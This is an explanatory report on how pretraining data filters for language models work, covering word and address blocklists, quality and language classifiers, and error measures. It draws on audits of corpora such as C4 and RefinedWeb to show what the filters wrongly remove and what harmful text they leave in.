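# Pretraining data filters: how they are described, what they remove by mistake, and what the descriptions reveal about harmful content that remains

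## How pretraining filters work and how their errors are measured

A pretraining data filter is an automatic rule or model that keeps some text out of a language model's pretraining corpus. This corpus is a very large body of text, mostly web pages, on which the model first trains by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Some filters look for signs of poor quality, because training on spam, menus and garbled pages wastes computing time. Toxicity filters target insults, hate speech and similar language, and hazard filters target knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

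Developers often publish information about their filters, ranging from one sentence on a filter's purpose to the complete code and data. This report calls any such publication a filter description. Outsiders usually have little other evidence of whether harmful text remains in a corpus. To judge how much they can learn from a description, they need to know how a corpus is built and how a filter's errors are measured.

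### From crawl to corpus

A corpus usually starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a free web archive, released 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. Developers pool many such crawls. The Allen Institute for AI pooled 104 of them, from mid-2013 to late 2024, for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how many documents remained after each processing step, starting from a pool of 252.6 billion documents, each the text of one saved page.

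First, an extraction program removes the browser code that makes up most of a saved page, along with the menus, advertisements and footers around the part that people read. For language selection, a small, fast classifier estimates how likely each document is to be in English (or whichever languages the model should handle), and the pipeline drops those that are unlikely to be. Deduplication removes copies, which are common because crawlers return to the same pages and websites copy one another. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, it cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. All five web corpora in a comparison table in *CORTEX* (2026) went through both language selection and deduplication.

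Filtering in the narrower sense selects documents by their characteristics, mostly their form. In the Olmo 3 pool, filters for very short and very long documents removed about 40% of the total, filters for excess symbols 22%, and a filter for repetitive text 12.5%. The filter on web addresses, which targets spam and adult sites, removed 0.9%. Together with language selection, these and a few smaller rules removed about 85% of the pool. A reader can therefore infer very little about the removal of pornography, let alone material about weapons, from a report that a developer discarded 85% of its web pages. After deduplication and a final selection by topic and quality, 3.15 billion web documents went into training, about one in eighty of the original pool.

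The order of the steps varies. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers tend to run broad filters that need little computation first and more demanding, specialised ones last. The Olmo 3 team left language selection until late because it was slow. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selected English pages and removed exact copies before anything else, and its address filter then removed about 5.5% of what remained, six times the share in Olmo 3. A filter's removal rate depends on which pages the earlier steps left in the pool. Since both the pools and the address lists differed, the percentages alone don't show which list was stricter.

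Pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. Dodge, Sap and colleagues counted 365 million documents in C4, a small corpus by present standards (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). Someone reading one document a minute without stopping would need almost 700 years to finish C4, and about 6,000 years to finish the web documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. Developers therefore use software to decide which documents to keep, and check samples to find out how good those decisions were.

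### A score and a threshold

Albalak and colleagues split every method of choosing training text into two parts: a function that gives each document a number, and a rule that turns the number into a decision. In a filter the rule is nearly always a threshold. A quality filter removes documents that score below its threshold; a toxicity filter removes those that score above. (Some quality filters also let a random few low scorers through, so as not to lose every unusual document.)

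A blocklist, a list of words or web addresses, in effect scores a document 1 if it contains an entry and 0 if it doesn't. A classifier is a trained model that gives a graded score for some property. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit, reports that documents from the web dataset FineWeb-Edu were kept only if they scored at least 3 for educational value, which left roughly 25% of the dataset's documents. Other filters score single lines or sentences and remove only those that fail, keeping the rest of the document.

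These scores only approximate what the developer cares about. The presence of a listed word is a proxy for obscenity, and a classifier's output is an estimate based on the examples it was trained on. A filter can therefore remove a document it should have kept, such as a medical page that contains a listed word, or keep one it should have removed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Developers often choose the threshold for practical reasons. Albalak and colleagues report that C4 required a probability of at least 0.99 that a document was in English, while later corpora used minimums of 0.65 and 0.5. They suspect this is partly because larger models need more text.

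### Counting the errors

An invented corpus contains 1,000 documents, 20 of which are targeted, meaning the filter should remove them. The filter removes 50 documents, 15 of them targeted. Each document falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is targeted and whether the filter removes it.

| | Targeted | Not targeted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Kept** | 5 | 945 | 950 |
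| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from the table.

- *Prevalence* is the share of the unfiltered corpus that is targeted: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- *Removal rate* is the share of all documents that the filter removes: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of the removed documents that really were targeted: 15 of 50, or 30%.
- *Recall* is the share of the targeted documents that the filter removed: 15 of 20, or 75%.
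- *Residual content* is the targeted text that the filter missed and that is still in the corpus: 5 documents, about 0.5% of the 950 that remain.

Precision and recall come from research on document search, where "retrieved" stands in the place of "removed". The textbook chapter *Evaluation* takes both from a list of six measurable quantities that the information scientist Cyril Cleverdon drew up in 1966. Each is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A filter that removes the whole corpus has a recall of 100%. The same invented filter at three thresholds shows the trade:

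| Threshold | Removed | Of these, targeted | Precision | Recall | Targeted documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 | 6 | 75% | 30% | 14 |
| Middle | 50 | 15 | 30% | 75% | 5 |
| Harsh | 200 | 19 | 9.5% | 95% | 1 |

Some developers report a single figure instead of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), usually their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The lenient and middle thresholds both have an F1 of 0.43, but one leaves 14 targeted documents in the corpus and the other leaves 5, so readers concerned about residual content can't rely on F1 alone.

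Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a worse measure. At the middle threshold, the filter decides correctly on 960 of the 1,000 documents, an accuracy of 96%. A filter that removes nothing is right about 980 of them, an accuracy of 98%. The University of Mannheim's *Evaluation in IR* lecture slides (2020) give the same figure for a search engine that finds nothing when 98% of documents are irrelevant to the query. Accuracy becomes less informative as the target gets rarer. In an example from the University of Cambridge, a system searches about a million documents for 80 relevant ones and finds 20. Its recall is 25%, but its accuracy is 99.99%.

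The word "recall" can refer to either column of the table. Li and colleagues report a precision of 90% for their rule-based filter and a recall of between 90% and 95% "for high-quality documents". Here, recall means the share of good text that gets through the filter. In the invented example, that share is 945 of 980, or 96%, and it would still be 96% if the filter had missed all twenty targeted documents.

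Error rates also depend on the documents used to measure them. Developers usually use a test set, a collection of documents that people (or a stronger model) have already labelled, and its make-up seldom matches that of the corpus. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on an Arabic language model, the developers tested quality classifiers on equal numbers of high- and low-quality examples. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but it changes precision drastically. If someone runs the invented filter, at its middle threshold, on 1,000 targeted and 1,000 other documents, it removes 750 of the targeted ones and about 36 of the others, so its precision is 95%. On the corpus, where targeted documents are rare, the same filter at the same threshold had a precision of 30%. Its recall is 75% in both cases, provided that the targeted documents in the test set are as hard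 to recognise as those in the corpus, which a developer has to check by looking at them.

Reading documents from the corpus is an easy way to estimate a filter's precision, but estimating recall this way takes much more work. To estimate precision, someone reads a random sample of the removed documents and counts how many the filter was right to remove. To estimate recall, someone also has to search the documents that the filter kept. In the example, only 5 of the 950 kept documents are targeted. A random sample of 100 would have about a 57% chance of containing none of the five, and the reader might then conclude that the corpus was clean. Albalak and colleagues see two ways to validate a filter made of simple rules, and they call both slow and expensive. One is to check by hand both what the filter removed and what it kept, and the other is to train a model on the filtered text and test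 the model.

### What a filter description can contain

Filter descriptions differ in how much of the four-cell table a reader can fill in from them. From weakest to strongest, the possible items are these:

1. **Stated aim.** The developer names what the filter should remove, for instance "sexual content". This gives the targeted column a heading and puts no number in it.
2. **Method.** The reader learns whether the filter is a blocklist, a classifier or something else, and perhaps which examples the classifier learned from.
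3. **Threshold.** The score of 3 in *OPEN-1B* is one. It means most to readers who can run the same classifier on documents of their own.
4. **Removal rate.** This supplies the totals of the two rows, 50 and 950 in the example.
5. **Error rates on a test set.** Precision and recall appear here for the first time, for documents that somebody chose and labelled.
6. **Error rates on the corpus itself.** These come from samples of the text that the filter actually sorted.
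7. **Released code and data.** Readers can rerun the filter, search the corpus and do their own counting.

Published descriptions rarely cover every filtering step in equal detail. Li and colleagues report the old and new thresholds for their rules, the number of documents after each stage, and error rates on a sample. They give the least detail about the next filter, which is the only step that bears on harmful content. It scores every document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes it if any one score is too low. They report that this filter reduced the number of documents from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion, but they call its thresholds "empirically determined" without stating them, and they do not separate the documents that failed on safety from those that were only badly written.

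Even the most open developers differ in what they release. When they publish code without data, readers must pay to recreate the data. The Olmo 3 team spent about $11,300 on rented computers to run its rules once, and Dodge and colleagues put a copy of C4 online because recreating it from the published scripts cost thousands of dollars. Developers may also publish the trained model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, but these scores measure the model, and connecting them to the filter takes further argument.

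Dodge and colleagues ask the makers of web corpora to document where the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters excluded. Excluded text fills the top row of the four-cell table. Residual content is in the bottom row, where the example has 5 such documents alongside 945 that belong there. Which of the seven items give a reader any information about the residual content?

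## Blocklists of words and web addresses

C4 is a good place to start because outsiders can examine almost everything about its word filter: the aim, the list, the code, and the text it removed. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the corpus was built from the April 2019 crawl of Common Crawl using a few simple rules. The rules kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They removed any line with the word "Javascript", since many pages carry a warning to switch it on. They also removed a whole page if it had fewer than five sentences or contained the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket (a sign of program code), or any word on a public list of "bad words".

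Under that last rule, one match is enough to discard a page, whatever the word means in context and however long the page is.

Raffel and colleagues explain the word rule only briefly. In parentheses, they list "offensive language" with placeholder text and source code as examples of content unlikely to help with the tasks they had in mind. The rule was one of several ways to get a cleaner corpus for experiments on language tasks, and they did not state a safety purpose for it.

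The list came from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) explains that the company used it to keep certain words out of its search autocompletion and recommendations. The test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and Shutterstock concedes that the answer is subjective and varies by culture. The company invites anyone to add entries, and the list has versions in 28 languages, including Klingon. A broad list suits autocompletion because a user only has to type a few more letters if a suggestion is wrongly suppressed. When the list is used to filter a corpus, the same mistake removes a whole document. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that Shutterstock's list flagged several times as many sentences about people as a list of hate-speech terms did.

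### What the C4 list removed

Dodge and colleagues published a second version of C4, made with every rule except the word list. The text found only in this version is what the list removed.

| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the word rule | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| Removed by the word rule | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |

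The rule removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the documents it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. Some of this difference in length must come from the rule itself, which is more likely to remove longer pages. If each word on a page has a small chance *p* of being on the list, a page of *n* words has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of containing at least one listed word. With *p* at one in 10,000, a 500-word page has a 5% chance of removal and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance. These figures are only an illustration, because real words cluster by topic, but a court judgment or a medical review does have many more chances to contain a listed word than a short product description. A developer who reports a removal rate should therefore specify whether it counts documents or tokens.

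To find out what the removed text was about, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents. They used a standard algorithm to sort the documents into 50 clusters, based on the words that were frequent in each document but rare elsewhere. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the documents. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

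The 31% is not quite the list's precision, because Dodge and colleagues labelled clusters rather than individual documents, and a largely sexual cluster may include some harmless pages. The stated aim was also wider than sex, and some of the remaining clusters corresponded to hate speech, so the precision for "offensive language" as a whole could be well above 31%. Still, the audit shows that the list removed a great deal of text on ordinary subjects, and that nobody could have predicted which subjects from the stated aim.

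In the second part of the audit, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns that refer to particular groups of people, such as "muslims", "females" and "bisexual". They measured whether pages with these mentions were removed more or less often than would be expected if mention and removal were unrelated. Mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal, ahead of mentions of race and ethnicity. The team then read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and found that 22% and 36% of them, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships.

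Each sample had only 50 documents, so the usual 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 13% to 35% for the first figure and 24% to 50% for the second. The figures also imply that most of the removed documents with these words were sexual or offensive, so the list was right about them more often than wrong. But it also removed legislative debate about same-sex marriage, which is the kind of text a model needs to write sensibly on the subject.

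The third part, on dialect, produced the best-known finding about C4. Dodge and colleagues used an existing statistical model to estimate how likely each document was to be in each of four varieties of English, then assigned the document to the most likely one.

| Most likely variety | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
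| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The gap is very large, but the model used to identify dialect is imprecise. It was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, matched to US census data on race and ethnicity, and web pages are written differently from tweets. The model also relies on word choice. Some words on the blocklist are common in casual speech, and one is a slur that Black speakers often use among themselves without offence. The model may therefore have classified some pages as African American English partly because of the words that got them removed, which would inflate the 42%. It is unknown how much of the gap this explains, but the effect would have to be strong to explain most of it.

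A developer could truthfully report that a filter removes 8% of documents without revealing that it removes two-fifths of the text in one dialect. Only 0.07% of the documents in the finished C4 fell into the African American English category. That share implies that the list removed roughly 185,000 such documents, well under 1% of the 30 million it removed in total.

Dodge and colleagues conclude that models trained on such a corpus will perform poorly on text by and about minorities. This is plausible, but they did not train a model to test it. The filtering did have a small effect on the model T5. Raffel and colleagues also used C4 to build T5's vocabulary, and since the word "sex" never appeared in the English text, T5 processes it as two fragments, "s" and "ex".

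### What the list missed

The audit examined documents that the list had removed, so it can't show how much offensive text the list left behind. Some could have remained, because *What's in the Box* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found both hate speech and adult material in Common Crawl.

Applied as described, the rule removes every page with a listed word, so its recall for those words is complete. Its recall for hateful or obscene content matters more to a reader, and is weaker because people can express contempt for a group in polite vocabulary. Dodge and colleagues give innuendo and microaggressions (small, often indirect slights) as examples. An essay arguing that some ethnic group is less than human may contain no obscenity, and its author may avoid slurs in order to look respectable.

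Later searches of C4 confirmed that unpleasant material had survived filtering. In 2023 *The Washington Post* analysed the corpus with the Allen Institute for AI, which had recreated it and supplied a list of its 15.7 million websites. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*, two of the journalists, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, describe spending days checking that sites whose names contained racial slurs, obscenities and references to pornography were really in the corpus. A search of the full text also returned 72,000 mentions of the word "swastika".

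The site names are stronger evidence than the swastika count, because histories of the Second World War and pages about Hindu symbols also use the word "swastika". None of C4's rules checked a page's address, so a site with a slur in its name could pass as long as the text on the page contained no listed word. The journalists showed that some hateful content remained, but a search for striking examples can't measure the filter's recall because it doesn't show how many hateful pages the crawl contained.

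### Address blocklists

A filter can also judge a page by its web address alone. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, for a corpus of five trillion tokens. They had noticed that word rules like C4's easily block medical and legal pages, so their two-part filter for adult content checked only the address.

The first was a blocklist of 4.6 million websites. Most developers who use such a list take it from UT1, a French collection. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) explains that schools usually use UT1 to control what pupils can open, and that people and automated programs both add to it. UT1 has separate lists by theme, and Penedo and colleagues chose ten.

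The second part scored the words in the address, to catch sites that nobody had listed yet. Penedo and colleagues wrote three lists of words by severity. An entry on the strictest list blocked an address if it appeared anywhere, even inside a longer string, because some sites break up or join words to escape detection. Words on the middle list, such as "porn", blocked an address only if they stood alone. The mildest list held words like "webcam", and it took two of them to block an address. This grading was meant to avoid blocking medical and legal sites. The team also kept short ambiguous strings off the strictest list because they occur inside harmless names like Massachusetts.

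The sizes of the ten UT1 lists show that the filter was mainly for blocking pornography. The adult list has 4,516,478 entries, about 99% of the total. Phishing and malware sites make up another 42,445. The list for hate and racism has 390, fewer than one in 11,000 of all entries, and no list covers weapons. A developer using lists like these could accurately write that a filter removes "adult and harmful sites", but nearly all of the filter's effect would be on pornography.

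Penedo and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective API, which scores text for rude or disrespectful language, and found RefinedWeb about as toxic as The Pile, an older corpus that draws on books, papers and forums as well as the web. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the address filter, because the two corpora differ in nearly every respect and nobody scored RefinedWeb with the filter switched off. The result is still what one would expect from a list with 390 hate sites. The team notes that Perspective's definition of toxicity leaves out social bias and harmfulness.

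Address lists make different mistakes from word lists because they block or allow whole sites. Penedo and colleagues found that commonly used blocklists included popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites, and they removed a number of these from the list by hand. An address list that blocks or allows a whole platform cannot keep its cookery blogs while removing its racist ones. Word lists check each page, so they would keep most of the cookery blogs.

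An address filter does not depend on how a page is worded, so it can remove a pornographic site that uses only euphemisms, and it works on languages that have no word list. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus built for as many languages as possible, applies an address blocklist for adult content before any step that depends on language.

Address lists also change over time. UT1 gets new entries two or three times a week, and its adult list grew from roughly 3.7 million entries in the copy that Abadji and colleagues used to 4.5 million in the copy used for RefinedWeb. If a description names the list but not its date, readers can't be sure which sites were on it.

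Blocklists of web addresses can also serve purposes unrelated to harmful content. Penedo and colleagues used theirs to block Wikipedia, Reddit, GitHub and several other well-known sources, because they expected other developers to add those separately and wanted to avoid duplicates. The blocklist's removal rate therefore includes pages removed to avoid duplication and isn't a measure of harmful content.

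### The case for blocklists

Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists for web corpora. Developers have gone on using them, and not only out of habit.

One reason is that filtering by address takes little computation. An address filter can run before the program extracts a page's text, which saves work in all the later steps. *Olmo 3* reports that address filtering took 1.68% of its pipeline's processing time, while the classifier for English took 14.3%.

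Blocklists are also easy to inspect. Anyone can read the Shutterstock list and object to an entry, and two people who apply the same version of it to the same text will always remove the same pages. A classifier is harder to inspect because its decisions depend on thousands or millions of learned numbers. Penedo and colleagues had this kind of worry when they ruled out machine-learned filters for everything except language selection. They wanted what they call neutral filtering, and they cite Dodge and colleagues as a reason to be careful about bias.

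That citation doesn't fit well with the conclusion they draw. The bias that Dodge and colleagues measured came from a word list, one of the simplest rules in use, so simplicity clearly doesn't prevent bias, though it does give a better chance of finding it afterwards. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's list because the crawl and scripts were public and the word rule was a separate step that they could leave out. With only the finished corpus, they would have had no removed documents to cluster. They could have read the list to see which words to worry about, but they could not have learned from it that two-thirds of the removed text fell outside the sexual clusters. So this defence of blocklists depends on the developer also making it possible to rebuild the unfiltered text.

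General test scores give little reason to drop the C4 list. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on several corpora and averaged their accuracy over six tasks. At three billion parameters, the model trained on C4 scored 59.6% and the one trained on RefinedWeb scored 59.8%. But the six tasks test things like completing everyday sentences and answering science questions in standard English, so a model could do well on all of them while performing poorly on the dialects that the list removed.

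### Blocklists in recent corpora

Blocklists of web addresses are still routine. Olmo 3, FineWeb2 and two corpora from 2026 all use them. Removing a document for a single blocklisted word has become less common but still happens.

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) kept a filter for adult websites but dropped the C4 word list because of how much text it removed. A version of their pipeline with the word list and other whole-document rules yielded 23.4 billion tokens from their test crawl. The final version, which deletes bad lines where it can and keeps the rest of the page, yielded 27.2 billion, and a small model trained on its output scored slightly higher (45.45 against 44.24 on their combined measure). They changed several rules at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dropping the list.

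Other developers have kept the word lists but changed the threshold for removal. Albalak and colleagues remark that it is often unclear whether a document should be removed for one match or only for several. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German-first model, describes a filter that uses the German and English versions of the Shutterstock list but removes a text only if listed words make up more than a set share of it. This removes the penalty on length, so a long novel is no longer dropped for one obscenity, but a long page with several slurs can also stay in. Some hazard filters instead use a list of biology terms only to pick documents for a second check.

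The strict version was still in use in late 2024. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch language model, uses a list that removes any document with even one match. The list includes "zak", which can be an insult but usually means a bag, and "pleuritis", an inflammation of the lining of the lungs. Dutch speakers do curse with the names of diseases, but the rule as described would also remove any Dutch page that explains how doctors treat pleuritis. *Fietje* calls the list strict and accepts the loss on the grounds that the model had already had its basic training and now needed only high-quality text. For future versions, it proposes adding automatic classifiers, which can take the rest of the page into account.

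## Quality and language classifiers

Good writing is hard to define with rules, so developers build quality classifiers from examples. They choose text they consider good, called the reference set, and train a small model to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The model then estimates how likely each new page is to have come from the reference set. Developers treat this estimate as a quality score and keep the highest-scoring pages.

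### Choosing the reference text

OpenAI filtered web pages for its 2020 model GPT-3 in this way. To study the filter, Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). Their reference set had 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, which consists of pages that popular Reddit posts linked to. For contrast, they took 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier learned a weight for each word or short sequence of words, and a page's score depends on the weights of those it contains.

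On new text, this classifier named the right source 91.7% of the time. The figure measures how well it separates two sources, not good writing from bad, because training treats every random web page as a bad example, including well-written ones.

OpenAI chose pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept, rather than keeping every page above a fixed threshold. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) call this "Pareto-biased sampling" in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

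Later developers kept the method but changed the reference set. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the classifier for DCLM, an open web corpus, which learned from single words and pairs of adjacent words. Its good examples were mostly conversations with GPT-4, along with popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Olmo 3* describes a classifier that uses the same two sources and two more sets of chatbot conversations. In these corpora, a "high-quality" page is roughly one that resembles a helpful answer to a question.

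FineWeb-Edu's filter is based on written instructions instead of a reference set. A large language model followed the instructions to rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model was then trained to reproduce the ratings, because running the large one on the whole web would cost too much. The small model inherits any faults in the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, gave the same instructions to students, whose ratings of 100 pages were on average 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The 100 pages were not a random sample, so the typical gap may be smaller. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also found that classifiers of this kind give the same information a higher score when it is written in a style like Wikipedia's.

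### What the score measures

In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring pages are the ones most like the reference set. They trained small models, with 350 million parameters, on successively smaller fractions of the top-scoring pages in a web corpus, and repeated the experiment with several reference sets. Stricter selection generally raised the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions.

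The team also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference set. Predictions improved steadily with stricter selection only when the reference set was ARC-Easy. With the other sets, they improved at first and then got worse, and with two of these, the models trained on the strictest selections did worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. If stricter selection brought the training text closer to the reference set, predictions should have kept improving with every set.

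The explanation lies in what the classifier estimates. Let *p*ref(*x*) be how common a page like *x* is in the reference set, and *p*web(*x*) how common it is on the web. An ideal classifier, trained on equal amounts of both, gives the page the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) / (*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*)).

The ranking depends only on the ratio between a kind of page's share of the reference set and its share of the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web. Its ratio is 2 and its score is 0.67. Another kind makes up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, so its ratio is 10 and its score is 0.91. The filter ranks the second kind higher, although the first is twenty times as common in the reference set. A high score means that a page resembles the reference set and is unusual for the web.

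Nait Saada and colleagues used the classifier to score the documents in the reference set and sorted them into tenths. As selection became stricter, models trained on the selected data got better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which looked most like ordinary web text. In effect, the filter had also rejected part of the text that defined quality. That part was less similar to the test questions, which would explain why test scores rose anyway.

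In another experiment, the team built a reference set large enough to train on. A model trained directly on this set answered 50.1% of the test questions correctly, while a model trained on web pages that a classifier had selected by comparison with the set answered 53.8%. The team concludes that quality filters help mainly by removing bad pages, and much less by finding pages like the good examples. Most of their experiments used small models and a single science test, so the size of the benefit may differ for larger models or other tests, but the mathematical point about ratios does not depend on model size.

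### Whose writing scores high

Gururangan and colleagues used US high school newspapers to find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter favours. Students everywhere write about similar subjects, and the team could use a school's location to match its newspaper to official statistics about the area. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools and ran their copy of the filter on them. They averaged the scores for each school and used a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

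Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each effect is small when taken alone. A school's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about one point higher for any one of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
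- four times as many students

By these estimates, a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than a school in a fully rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. But all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

Subject matter had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The regression on schools did not include topic, so some of the gap between rural and urban schools may come from what the students chose to write about, though a lower score reduces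 a page's chance of staying in the corpus whatever the cause.

The team also compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the examiners' marks hardly predicted the filter's score, but the essay question did. Answers to a question about advertising scored far above the rest. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. So a developer who uses this filter has no grounds to claim that it removes false or badly argued text.

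### Quality filters as topic filters

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered much more of the web than school newspapers do by using the pages on which people and organisations describe themselves. They found 10.3 million websites with such a page and used it to work out each site's main topic and location, and whether an individual or an organisation ran it. They then ran six quality filters and four language classifiers on one other page from each site.

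For most of the filters, Lucy and colleagues examined which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth. If scores were unrelated to topic, about 10% of the pages on every topic would remain. With pages linked from Reddit as the reference set, 32% of the pages from news and media sites remained. With Wikipedia as the reference set, research and university sites kept the largest share of their pages, at 26%, while pages from cleaning and repair businesses were heavily over-represented in the lowest-scoring tenth. The researchers conclude that some quality classifiers act as topic filters.

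Knowing a filter's reference set is not enough to predict which topics it favours. Two of the quality filters learned from Wikipedia. One was a classifier of the GPT-3 type, and the other scored each page by how predictable it was to a simple language model trained only on Wikipedia. Their average scores for the 50 topics had a rank correlation of only 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The predictability filter agreed much more closely with a classifier that only detects English (0.86).

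The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', although the team had expected organisations' pages to score higher because organisations can pay editors and tend to write formally. A set of simple rules from the language model Gopher, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. This is partly because organisations run most of the sites that list products for sale, but the difference persisted within topics for nearly all the filters. Organisations' pages were also shorter and more repetitive, and most of the filters scored short pages lower. A filter meant to favour polished prose can therefore favour personal blogs over company websites, largely because bloggers write more.

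Newer classifiers also change the mix of topics. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and used two current classifiers in turn to select the best 29 billion. These are some of the resulting shares:

| Topic | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
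| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

One of the two classifiers raised the share of text on entertainment and games, and the other lowered it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) also reports that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text on education and history than the corpus it was filtered from, and a smaller share on business, film and travel.

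To measure how much the mix of topics and page formats matters, Wettig and colleagues copied each classifier's proportions but chose pages at random within each group. For FineWeb-Edu, this produced 84% of the classifier's average gain on nine tests, so most of the benefit came from changing the mix and only a little from finding better pages within each group. For DCLM the figure was 35%, so that classifier depends more on differences between pages in the same group. Olmo 3's developers control the mix directly by dividing each topic into 20 quality tiers, so they compare a page about cookery only with other pages about food.

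The sentence "we removed low-quality text" doesn't specify any property that a reader could look for on a page. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated as high quality in one Common Crawl release. Both classifiers chose only 10.1% of the 11.4 million pages that at least one chose. Two developers could therefore use different classifiers, publish the same sentence, and train on largely different text.

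Developers can also easily move the line between high and low quality. When Su and colleagues combined three classifiers and used the highest score for each text, 25% of the text counted as high quality, compared with 8% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. Models trained on the two selections had nearly the same average test score (59.4 and 59.0). Another developer can therefore train on much of the text that a FineWeb-Edu user discards as low quality, with no loss in average test score. A reader needs to know at least the reference set or rating instructions, the method and the threshold to learn anything about the content, and even these don't show how much toxic text remains.

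### Language classifiers

A language classifier is built similarly, but with example text for each language instead of a single reference set. Its stated aim is much clearer, since people mostly agree on whether a page is in English, but it still makes more errors on text from some parts of the world than from others.

Lucy and colleagues tested four language classifiers on pages that had already passed a lenient check for English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe when used at a strict setting that removed the lowest-scoring 5.2% of all pages. The Pile's developers used CLD2 with a much lower threshold, so the ratio in their corpus may have been different.

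The team examined the passages that the classifiers had not recognised as English and found two causes. Some passages were in English but full of product names, personal names or place names from outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or included a translation beside the English text. A classifier that scores a whole page at once can give the English text on a bilingual page a low score because of the other language.

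Topic explains part of the regional gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian websites belonged to a cluster about manufacturing and equipment, which scored low everywhere. But pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four classifiers after the team accounted for topic and length. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

An "English only" dataset contains documents that scored above a language classifier's threshold for English, so mixed documents can still include text in other languages. An English word list or toxicity classifier may not recognise harmful content in that text.

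### Scientific prose and hazardous text

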